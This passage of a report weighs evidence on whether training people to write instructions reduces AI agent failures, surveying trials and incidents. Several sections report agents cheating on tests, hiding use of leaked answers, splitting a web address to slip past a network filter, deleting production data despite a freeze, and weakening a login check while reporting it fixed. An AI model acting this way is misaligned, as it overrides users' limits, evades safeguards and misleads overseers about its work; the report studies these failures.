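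For some models, the ban worked better when the agent was also given an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues told models that they could submit a phrase calling for human help, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger projects then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed far less. Users can apply this by saying in their instructions what the agent should do when it gets stuck, although here the harness also had to recognise the phrase and stop the run.

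Anthropic used the same idea in a general cautionary text for a separate evaluation of more than 100 coding tasks. The text instructs the model to stop and ask if anything is unclear, change only the files it has been asked to change, get approval before anything irreversible and report failures honestly. With that text, Mythos Preview almost always avoided irreversible operations. The text is only a few sentences long and isn't specific to any task, so an employer could give it to all staff to paste into a standing instructions file. Employers may therefore get much of the benefit of forbidding bad behaviour without a course. A course would be worth paying for only if it taught users to supply what no template can, such as which folder they mean.

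Later tests gave mixed results on whether agents obey written limits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, found that instructions against overeager behaviour still reduced it on blocked computer tasks, but that Mythos 5 overstepped slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 under every wording. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 found that model less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints. In internal monitoring, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

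Prohibiting an action can also make agents less likely to report it when they do it anyway. In tests of Mythos 5 and other Claude models, Anthropic left the answers to some problems where the models could stumble on them. When the instruction described using leaked answers as "cheating", all the models became less likely to mention in their final reports that they had used them. Even when the instruction explicitly asked for any leak to be reported, Mythos 5 failed to do so in around a quarter of the runs in which it had seen one. If a user writes "do not cheat", a report that mentions no cheating is therefore not proof that the agent complied.

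### What the users had written in four incidents

In real incidents, an agent may violate a limit because it knows the rule and ignores it, because it accepts the rule but has its facts wrong, or because nobody stated the limit. Only the third case is a clear target for user training, because in the first two the user had already written the kind of instruction a course would teach.

In the Replit incident of July 2025, an agent appears to have ignored a stated rule. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The agent still deleted data from the live database, more than 1,200 records according to Qu and colleagues. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, but the account of how the freeze was worded comes from Lemkin. If his account is accurate, clearer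 instructions would have added little, because he had already forbidden all changes, which would include deleting records.

Agents have also broken rules in the same direct way in tests. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, the instructions forbade Mythos 5 to use the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model then split the address into fragments so the filter would not recognise it. In its visible reasoning, it described this step as a check on whether the network was reachable. An agent's explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it broke a rule, and investigators should give more weight to the commands in the log.

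PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running a Claude Opus model deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Jer Crane of PocketOS, written rules already prohibited destructive commands. Ji and colleagues treat the case as underspecification because the instruction did not confine the agent to staging. But a rule against destructive commands should have stopped the deletion in either environment.

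The mismatch between the task and the damage suggests that a factual mistake played a part. An agent that mistakes a production database for a disposable test copy may conclude that a rule against destruction does not cover that database. Training might help to a limited extent by teaching users to write the exact name of the permitted system next to the prohibition, which UnderSpecBench suggests would lower the risk. Naming the system would not help if the agent is wrong about which system a command will reach, because the user cannot correct a belief that the agent never mentions.

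In September 2026 an agent deleted 48,000 files after its user had ordered it to leave the originals alone. It is unclear from the order alone whether the agent disregarded it or mistook originals for copies. A list of the protected folders could help prevent such a mistake but would do little to stop an agent that disregards what it reads. In either case the user had stated the limit, so the loss is not an example of what happens when users fail to state one.

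The law professor William Baude made a more ordinary request in November 2026, when he asked an agent to renumber a set of lecture notes and it mishandled them. He described the change but not its limits. Someone with training might have added "change only the numbers and leave every other word as it is", and of the four cases, this is the one where training could most clearly have helped. Yet almost any human assistant would have understood that limit without being told, so leaving it out does not make the result the user's mistake alone.

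The public usually learns what users wrote in such cases from the users themselves, who may remember the warnings they gave better than the ones they left out. An organisation that investigates its own incidents can avoid this problem by keeping the full instruction and the command log. Without these records, it cannot tell whether the user left out a limit or the agent ignored one, and it may pay for training that could not have prevented the failure.

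Even when a limit really is missing, the user may find it hard to supply in advance. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user reports that a test is failing with the message "unauthorized" and asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 replaced the substance of the login check with a comment and reported the problem fixed. The user could have written "do not weaken the login check", but only if they had imagined that an agent might do so.

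## How much people differ in writing instructions

Few users would think to protect the login check, but some may foresee such problems more often than others. A course would help little if everyone wrote instructions equally well, or if people learned the skill on their own.

### Habits from talking to people

Early research suggested that beginners had much to learn. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot that talked cooks through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Participants could test a new instruction on several conversations, but they mostly just tried one thing to see what happened. They tended to decide that an instruction worked after a single good reply, or to abandon an approach after a single bad one.

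Participants' experience of instructing other people also misled them. Colleagues don't usually need to hear an instruction twice, and people rarely teach adults by writing out sample conversations. Repeating instructions and giving examples often worked better with GPT-3 than a plain request, but participants were reluctant to do either.

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes similar misunderstandings among 16 people who asked a chatbot for help with software. One thought the chatbot "works same as a search engine". Only two participants broke the task into steps, wrote their requests accordingly and got the output they wanted. Some considered written guidelines unnecessary because they found it faster to keep adjusting their own wording. Trial and error is reasonable with a chatbot, where a bad answer wastes a few seconds, but an agent that can delete files may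 do damage on the first attempt.

### What people learned without a course

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied the skill on a much larger scale. They ran two preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The final sample was 3,750 participants, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Neither experiment involved an agent, since DALL-E only returned pictures.

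In one experiment, 1,893 people tried to copy a target image as closely as possible. In the other, 1,857 people designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Everyone had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the base payment. Jahani and colleagues randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt without the user's knowledge. A program scored each copy by its similarity to the target, and a language model compared the logos in pairs.

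People with DALL-E 3 produced better pictures, but they also wrote prompts that were about 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra words were probably description and not padding. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the writing, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts again on DALL-E 3:

gain from the model = (DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3) − (the same prompts on DALL-E 2)

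gain from adaptation = (DALL-E 3 users' prompts on DALL-E 3) − (DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3)

The table gives the total gain in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the participants' scores were spread.

| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from the newer model | 0.19 standard deviations | 0.57 standard deviations |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
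| Share due to users adapting | 48% | 7% (not statistically significant) |
| Change in the gain when GPT-4 rewrote prompts | −58% | +3% (not statistically significant) |

Jahani and colleagues conclude that adaptation matters most when the user has a fixed target. Adaptation accounted for 48% of the gain in image copying and 7% of the gain in logo design. The total gain in copying was small, though the result is often quoted as showing that half the benefit of better AI comes from the user. Adaptation improved the copies by about 0.09 standard deviations and the logos by about 0.04, while the newer model itself contributed about 0.10 for copies and 0.53 for logos. The two scoring methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between the percentages seems to come mainly from how much more the newer model helped with logos.

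The participants received no training but improved by trial and error within a single session, which shows that people can learn the skill without a teacher. Neither experiment tested whether teaching would have helped them improve further. In MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the image-copying experiment, co-author David Holtz says the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers.

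Copying an image has a definite goal, as many agent tasks do, but it is easier. Participants could see the target, so they did not need to remember or discover any facts. They also saw each result immediately and could try again without doing any harm. By contrast, an office manager who asks an agent to tidy up the backups may not learn what the instruction lacked until someone needs a missing file.

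Automatic rewriting made the copies worse because GPT-4, which had the user's words but not the target image, often added details or changed the phrasing in ways that did not fit the image. Rewriting shrank DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%, but people with rewritten prompts still did better than people using DALL-E 2. MIT Sloan overstates the result by describing it as a 58% fall in performance.

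### Whether experienced users get more from real work

Usage records cover real tasks, but they show less clearly what causes success. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for its Claude models at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference fell to about 3 points when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points when they also controlled for the model, type of use and country. Most of this evidence concerns chatbot conversations, not agent runs.

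The difference may show that people learn from practice, but it could also appear if nobody learned anything. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half have work that suits the product and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 60% of the time, so the average is 70%. If half of the less successful group give up within six months, the 75 experienced users who remain average 73.3%, although none of them has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and adds that early users may have been more technical from the start. Comparing people on the same kind of task removes only part of the problem, because one person's version of the task can be harder than another's.

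Experienced users also behave differently after the first message. They were 8.7 percentage points less likely to simply hand Claude an instruction, and more likely to work through a task in several rounds, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. If practice does explain their success, they may have learned partly how to check and correct the work, which a course on writing the opening instruction would not teach.

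Experienced users also give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving each action beforehand to watching and stepping in.

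This may reflect growing trust, but the product asks for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) that some users may simply be setting it up to suit their preferences. Either way, experience does not necessarily reduce harm. An expert may finish more tasks and still have more action-boundary violations, because nothing stops the agent before it acts.

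Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring skill itself. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse.

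| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions of similar value, on the same kind of work and subject, in the same month and by people in the same broad occupation group. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, and experts do only modestly better than intermediates. If the pattern is causal, training would help novices most, and a refresher for competent staff would achieve little.

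The ratings may exaggerate the difference because Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. When a session goes badly, the agent may correct the user more, which makes the user look less expert. Skilled users may also be more likely to produce hard evidence of success, such as saved code and passing tests, whatever the quality of the result.

Even if the whole difference is real, instruction-writing skill may not be its main cause. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it handles wrongly. Claude would rate that accountant as an expert because of knowledge from accounting work, not from a course in writing instructions. A coding background made less difference. People in software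 occupations achieved success backed by hard evidence in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

### When the model does well alone and badly with users

The largest gap between what a model can do and what people get from it comes from a medical study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical situations and decided which conditions the patient might have and what care they needed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

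When given the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming conditions.

What users wrote was part of the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them instead of waiting for a complete account.

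But much of the loss came after the model had answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about 69% on average. The success rate therefore fell about 26 percentage points between the full description and the conversation, and at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. Better instructions could reduce the first drop, although some of it came from models misreading what users had told them. The second drop would change little, because the models had already mentioned a relevant condition. They offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor at choosing between them.

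An agent does the work itself, so its user doesn't have to turn advice into action in the same way. But someone still has to check that the finished work is right, and a user who misses a correct diagnosis in a short chat may also miss a wrong figure in a long spreadsheet.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Stronger models may ask better questions and offer fewer wrong suggestions, but better medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because the models in the study already had enough. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did, and their results did not predict which situations real people would find hard. This is a reason to be cautious about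 the experiments in which agents questioned simulated users who knew every missing fact, since real users may answer less completely.

### Phrasing matters less than it did, but content still matters

Some early advice on writing prompts was about phrasing, such as telling the model to think step by step or to act as an expert. This advice had a basis at the time. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that a simple trigger phrase led models to reason step by step, and that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could strongly affect the results of open models.

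More recent models seem much less sensitive to how a prompt is written. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Ku tried three prompts with each model: the question alone, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method, and an order to reply with only a letter. None of the eight models showed a significant difference in overall accuracy. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively.

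A model already scoring 98% has little room to improve, but the expert role also did not significantly help the two smallest models, which scored only about 57% and 63% with the bare question. Their results varied more, so Ku could not rule out small effects for them. The questions also included every necessary fact, so the experiment shows only that phrasing adds little when no information is missing.

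*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested a different kind of question, whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. It used a language model to reword the prompts without changing any fact, number or option, and kept the 262 versions that passed its checks. It detected no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four recent models. But an average can hide changes in individual answers, and *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, warns that slight rephrasing can change the output. It also notes that the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. This makes it easy to credit a new wording with a change that happened by chance, as the participants in 2023 did when they trusted a single good reply.

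The survey's other recommendations are about content: more detailed specifications, appropriate constraints and follow-up messages. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of content and style in prompts that beginning programming students had written to generate code. The researchers changed the prompts' technical vocabulary to see whether it caused success or failure, and traced how students edited their prompts after a failure. Poor vocabulary was associated with failure, but it mattered less than the information in the prompt, which predicted success. Students got stuck when they made trivial edits.

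Better models can close part of the gap between users. In Jahani and colleagues' image-copying task, the newer model raised the lowest scores by about twice as much as the highest. Most of this narrowing came from the model rather than from changes in how people wrote. It is less clear whether this happens in real coding work. Anthropic found that success rates rose over seven months for both software workers and everyone else, but the gap of about five points between them in sessions that produced code stayed the same.

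A model can improve an instruction's phrasing by itself, and a stronger model will fill in more of the missing content correctly, but the user still has to supply some of that content. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

An employer can use this distinction to judge a syllabus before paying for it. "Act as an experienced archivist" gives the agent no information about the firm's backups, and the phrase may become pointless with the next model. An instruction like "Move anything older than 90 days to the archive drive, and ask before you touch client records" includes details that only someone at the firm could know.

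## What courses in instruction writing achieve in trials

Researchers have tested a handful of courses, mostly on students and with chatbots or code generators rather than agents. They measured what people wrote, how good the resulting output was, or how confident people felt. None of them counted agent failures, and there seems to be no published trial that did. Any claim that a course cuts agent failures by a certain percentage is therefore an extrapolation from these other measures.

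### Practice in stating requirements

One of the clearest gains comes from a trial with only 30 beginners, reported in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024). They were randomly assigned to one of two courses. One taught standard prompt engineering, which tends to emphasise techniques such as giving the model a role or telling it to think step by step. In the other, learners practised stating requirements, which describe what the finished product should do, and an automated tutor commented on what they had left out or got wrong. For example, when a learner asked for a game board with an empty 6×8 grid, the tutor pointed out that the dimensions seemed to be reversed.

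Before and after the course, the beginners read sample conversations with an application, such as a travel adviser, and wrote a prompt to reproduce the application. Ma and colleagues graded both the requirements in the prompt and the resulting output. The requirements group gained 20% and the standard group 1%. Scores for the requirements and the output were strongly correlated.

The advantage of training persisted with better technology. A popular tool that rewrites prompts automatically improved people's requirements but did not close the gap created by training. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, a more advanced reasoning model, the output matched people's stated requirements more closely, so stating them was still worthwhile.

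Beginners in this trial could find every requirement in the sample conversations, but in an office, a requirement may not be on the screen. The tutor also had a list of the correct requirements to compare with the learner's, which no tool in an office would have.

In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor that works without such a list. It runs inside a programmer's editor, scores a prompt from 0 to 100 on eight qualities, and generates code from the prompt, without showing it to the programmer, to find what goes wrong. It then asks a question, such as what the function should do if the input list is empty, and leaves the programmer to revise the prompt. Fifteen professional developers at Accenture, the firm that built the tutor, used it for 60 minutes. Each wrote prompts for three tasks beforehand and three different tasks afterwards, without the tutor's help.

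The average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7. Clarity didn't improve (79.9 before, 79.7 after), while the scores for stating constraints and handling errors each rose by about 16 points from a little over 50. These developers already wrote clearly but left things out. Years of programming experience were almost unrelated to the initial scores.

These scores are weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, and the tasks in the second round may have been easier to describe. The same model, with the same setup, both tutored and examined the developers, so they may partly have learned what that model scores highly. The rest of the evidence is self-reported. All 15 developers agreed that the session had improved their writing, and 87% believed that their new prompts could lead to better code, but Mehra and colleagues did not measure code quality.

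### What students still did six weeks later

A much larger trial tested how long the skill lasts. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, randomly assigned all 1,024 students in a first-year programming course to four kinds of teaching, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage. The aim was to teach students to ask an AI for tutoring instead of answers. In each test, students read about a classmate who was stuck on some code and wrote a prompt to help the classmate learn.

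Research assistants scored the prompts on six elements: the AI's role, the learner's level, the context of the problem, what the learner finds difficult, what the AI must not give away, and how it should teach. Before the teaching, students scored about 24% of the maximum.

| Teaching | Median time | Gain immediately afterwards | Gain after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points |
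| Reading three worked examples | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points |
| Building prompts by choosing from options | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing, then writing with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points |

The trial had no untaught group, so the reminder is the baseline. The longest lesson, which took half an hour, beat the reminder by 43 points immediately and by 18 points six weeks later, at the end of term.

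These results give a rough estimate of g, the share of missing content that a trained writer supplies. Students in the longest lesson started with 77% of the elements missing and had gained 24 points after six weeks, which is 31% of what was missing. Subtracting the reminder's effect leaves about 23%, not far from the 30% assumed in the earlier invented example.

The six elements are not equally useful to an agent, and giving the AI a role adds no facts about the task. The context of the problem and the learner's difficulty come closest to the information an agent needs, and students already supplied over half of it before any teaching. Six weeks later, the gains on these two elements were indistinguishable from zero in every group. Gains in saying what the AI must not do, the closest element to setting limits for an agent, had also shrunk substantially. For the content that matters most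 to agents, g may therefore be much lower than 23%.

The later test may understate what students remembered. It was one optional question at the end of a handwritten exam, about a database topic the course hadn't covered, and people struggle to describe the context of a problem they don't understand. However, the scoring rubric came from the same framework as the lessons, so high scores show that students adopted that framework. The gain might be smaller under a different definition of a good prompt.

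The trial offers less evidence about a, the share of occasions on which people use the skill. Students in all four groups reported asking an AI for this kind of help more than once a week, and those given the longest lesson did not report asking more often than those who had read two sentences. Writing improved considerably, but final exam scores, which it was meant to raise, did not differ significantly between the groups, with averages between 67% and 71%. The results rule out large differences, though a gain of a few points could have gone undetected.

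### Whether the output gets better

Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, tested whether the code students obtained worked. They analysed results from 55 engineering students, most of whom were not taking a programming course. Some attended a 45-minute lesson on describing a program to an AI, while the others spent the same time learning to read code. The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to one lesson or the other.

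The lesson covered inputs and outputs, ways of transforming data, conditions, unusual cases, and how to revise a prompt that fails. Students learned a template with blanks for the input, the output, the rule connecting them and an example, then practised on three problems. In the tests, they saw pairs of inputs and outputs, worked out the rule and described it to a model, which wrote the code. A program then checked whether the code gave the right results.

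Scores rose by 10.8 percentage points after the prompting lesson and by 1.1 points after the other lesson. The difference, about three-quarters of a problem out of eight, was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056; 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 1.5 problems).

If unsolved work counts as failure, the failure rate in the prompting group fell from about 54% to 43%, a relative reduction of 20%, compared with 2% in the other group. The 20% reduction is far larger than the 1% to 3% estimated from the earlier formula for ordinary agent work, but the test was unusually favourable to training. Students took it minutes after the lesson, in the format they had just practised, and knew it tested that skill, so the formula's a was close to 1. They had all the information they needed in front of them. Tran, who had designed the lesson, also taught every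 session.

Working professionals using an older model showed no such improvement. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop in April 2024. It covered examples, step-by-step reasoning and repeated refinement of a prompt. Each journalist wrote a short social media post with the help of ChatGPT-3.5 about one medical article before the workshop and another afterwards. Experts who didn't know which posts came after the training took off points for errors and added points for depth.

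The number of journalists who gave the model relevant context rose from 12 to 20, and the number who refined their prompts repeatedly rose from 16 to 21. The average expert score improved from −1.31 to −0.69 for an article on psychiatric hospitalisation but fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for one on gun violence. Bashardoust and colleagues describe both score changes as non-significant in their text, although their results table gives p-values below 0.05.

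The paper suggests that the training examples may have suited the psychiatric article better, or that the model became evasive about gun violence. A simpler explanation is that the journalists who wrote about gun violence first may have been better at the task. Half of the journalists wrote about it first and half wrote about it second, so the before and after scores for each article come from different people. Those who wrote about it first did better than the others on both articles, by 0.75 points when they were untrained and by 0.62 points when they were trained. Averaged over the two articles, the change after training is about −0.07 points, or practically nothing.

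Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, found that both writing and conversations improved after training, but could not show that the training was the cause. They asked 107 people who had hardly used ChatGPT to make it act as a teacher on the dangers of social media. The participants tried three times, learned one of three sets of guidelines, and tried three more times. Because every participant was trained, the rise in success could have come from the three earlier practice runs at the same task.

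### Which lessons reached real work

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at what trained people wrote for their own use, whereas people in a trial know that someone will mark their prompts. A self-paced online course, designed to take about four hours a week for nine weeks, taught 87 university educators to write instructions for chatbots. As an assignment, the educators built 214 chatbots for their own work, such as tutors and guides to course policies, and 36 of these reached real users. The researchers examined the instructions and more than 17,000 messages over a year and a half.

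These chatbots are not agents, and an educator who builds one is acting as a developer. But the educators' instructions resemble the standing rules a user might put in a context file, and other people later tested those instructions in ways the educators hadn't planned for.

| Taught element | Share of the 214 chatbots with it | Did the template prompt for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context about users and setting | 90% | Yes |
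| Role for the chatbot | 88% | Yes |
| Steps to follow | 87% | Yes |
| Educator's own instructions on style | 66% | Yes, with a stock sentence |
| Educator's own limits on behaviour | 50% | Yes |
| Worked examples to imitate | 31% | No |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 2% | No |

The educators mostly used the techniques included in the template and rarely added others that the course had taught. Leaving out one of these, the instruction to reason step by step, probably does little harm with current models. The template also made it easy to write prompts without much thought. Of the prompts without the educator's own style instructions, 96% kept the stock sentence unchanged, and 13% of all prompts still contained unfilled blanks.

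Here too, prompts often left out limits. Excluding the untouched templates, every prompt described something the chatbot should do, but 29% mentioned no limitation, and fewer than 2% mentioned confidentiality. An office manager who wrote instructions this way would describe the tidying in detail but forget to say which records the agent must not touch.

Educators were not tested before the course or compared with an untrained group, so these figures don't show how much of what they did afterward was due to the training. They may have used the same elements without it, especially since the platform supplied the template.

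The study also comes closest to measuring failures. About 75% of the chatbots' replies to real users matched what the chatbots' instructions described. Chatbots that had been tested more by their builders did not fail less often, although a sample of only 36 chatbots could have missed a real benefit. More testing may not have helped because builders tested the wrong things. Their own conversations covered 91% of the ordinary uses that later occurred, but only 26% of the attempts to misuse the chatbot, such as getting it to write a student's assignment.

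Giving students the answer outright made up 38% of the failures with real users, and 92% of those cases involved chatbots whose instructions already prohibited it. The 92% figure is partly a product of the scoring, since giving an answer seldom counts as a failure if the chatbot has no rule against it, so it doesn't prove that written rules don't work. The result does show that these builders needed something other than a lesson on writing the rule. Users asked eight of the chatbots for answers, but the builders had tried this beforehand on only two of them.

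### When training may make results worse

The best-known evidence of harm comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompt engineering in videos and documents. About half of the consultants worked on tasks that suited the model, such as inventing and marketing a new shoe. The others advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth.

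The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interview notes changed the correct answer.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on the suitable tasks (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Correct answer on the brand task | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
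| Average time on the brand task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the brand recommendation, as rated by graders | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the suitable tasks, the overview added about 0.2 points to the 1.3 that access to GPT-4 had provided, a small but statistically significant gain. On the brand task, 40% of the consultants who had received the overview were wrong, compared with 29% of those who had only GPT-4 and 16% of those who had no AI.

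The gap of 10.6 percentage points between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance. A simple calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 22 points. The evidence that using GPT-4 hurt consultants' performance on this task is much stronger than the evidence that the overview hurt it further. Still, the result does not support the idea that a short course protects people from a model's mistakes.

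Overreliance, or accepting an AI's output without enough checking, is a plausible mechanism. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". Training could strengthen this tendency by teaching people to get polished answers, which look more trustworthy whether or not they are right. The overview group's recommendations were the most coherent and the most often wrong, and that group spent the least time on the task. But nobody measured how carefully the consultants checked the answers, and they may have saved time on writing instead. According to a Harvard Business School summary, professionals have no obvious signal that a task is beyond the model, so even a cautious user may not know when to check more carefully.

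A course can also raise confidence more than ability. In the trial by Tran and colleagues, confidence in using AI for programming rose by 35 points on a 100-point scale after the prompting lesson, and by 22 points among students who had learned only to read code and whose results had barely changed. An employer who judges a course by asking staff whether they feel more capable may therefore get a favourable answer even if the course taught them nothing about writing instructions.

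Other trials give less reason to worry. Among the programming students, confidence and skill tended to rise together, and students whose confidence had outgrown their skill did not do worse in the exam. After the workshop, the journalists rated their expertise higher but found ChatGPT slightly less helpful, although the drop in helpfulness was not statistically significant. Several complained about its style and reliability after two hours of hands-on work. Practice that exposes a model's weaknesses may lead to less trust than videos about using it well, but no trial has compared the two directly.

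The techniques a course teaches can also make results worse. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested two elaborate prompting methods on 36 clinical cases with three models. The methods helped with choosing diagnostic tests, the hardest of five tasks, but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the others. The experiment did not involve a course, but staff who learn one method and apply it to every task may have the same problem.

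Overreliance may do more harm with agents because they can act before anyone checks their work. A course that teaches staff to write instructions but not to check the results could make them more willing to delegate work that needs supervision.

### Which kind of teaching has the best support

The courses differ in what they taught, what the researchers compared them with, and how far along the chain they measured.

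| Trial | Main teaching method | Compared with | Link measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Stating requirements, with feedback | Standard prompt training | Writing and output quality |
| Mehra and colleagues | Questions about the learner's own prompts | Nothing | Writing |
| Xiao, Ye and colleagues | Six-part structure, taught in three ways | A two-sentence reminder | Writing |
| Tran and colleagues | Template and guided practice | A lesson on reading code | Output quality |
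| Bashardoust and colleagues | Prompting techniques and refinement | Work before the course | Writing and output quality |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Three different sets of guidelines | Each other | Writing and output quality |
| Xiao, Wang and colleagues | Template, techniques and a real project | Nothing | Writing and output quality |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Videos and documents on prompting | GPT-4 without them, and no AI | Output quality |

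Practice in stating requirements, with feedback on what is missing, has the best support. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, it led to better writing and output than standard training did. Among the programming students, writing with feedback led to the largest gain after six weeks. The approach also fits the evidence that missing content causes more trouble than poor phrasing. But the support comes from two trials, one with 30 people and another that measured only writing, and neither separated the effect of the feedback from that of the other teaching.

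The kind of feedback trainees get probably matters. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which beginning programmers did not necessarily improve in 75 minutes when they saw only the generated code and whether it passed its tests. A writer can know that a result is wrong without knowing which fact the instructions left out. An employer comparing courses could ask whether trainees write instructions for their own work and whether someone points out what they omitted.

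Feedback also takes time. The programming students who wrote their own prompts took about 26 minutes longer than those who only chose from options, and scored 7 points higher six weeks later. For 1,000 employees, that would add more than 400 hours of work. The shorter version may suit staff who rarely use agents better.

Templates take even less effort, and people do use them. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared bare requests with versions rewritten using a short checklist of rules, context and answer format. The rewritten versions scored an average of 7.5 out of 8, compared with 5.7 for the bare ones. The experiment covered only four tasks with three chatbots, trained nobody, and used requests as vague as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The better holiday plans came from prompts that stated a budget and a travel style, which someone had to supply. A blank in a template can remind the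 office manager to name the files to keep, but people don't always fill in the blanks, as the educators' templates showed.

General techniques and tips have the weakest support. Standard prompt training produced a gain of 1% in the trial by Ma and colleagues, and the workshop for journalists changed their habits but did not improve their posts overall. Koyuturk and colleagues found no significant difference between their own task-specific guidelines, patterns from a published catalogue, and advice generated by ChatGPT. With groups of 20, 57 and 30 people, they could have missed a modest difference, but the result gives employers little reason to pay extra for a consultant's proprietary tips.

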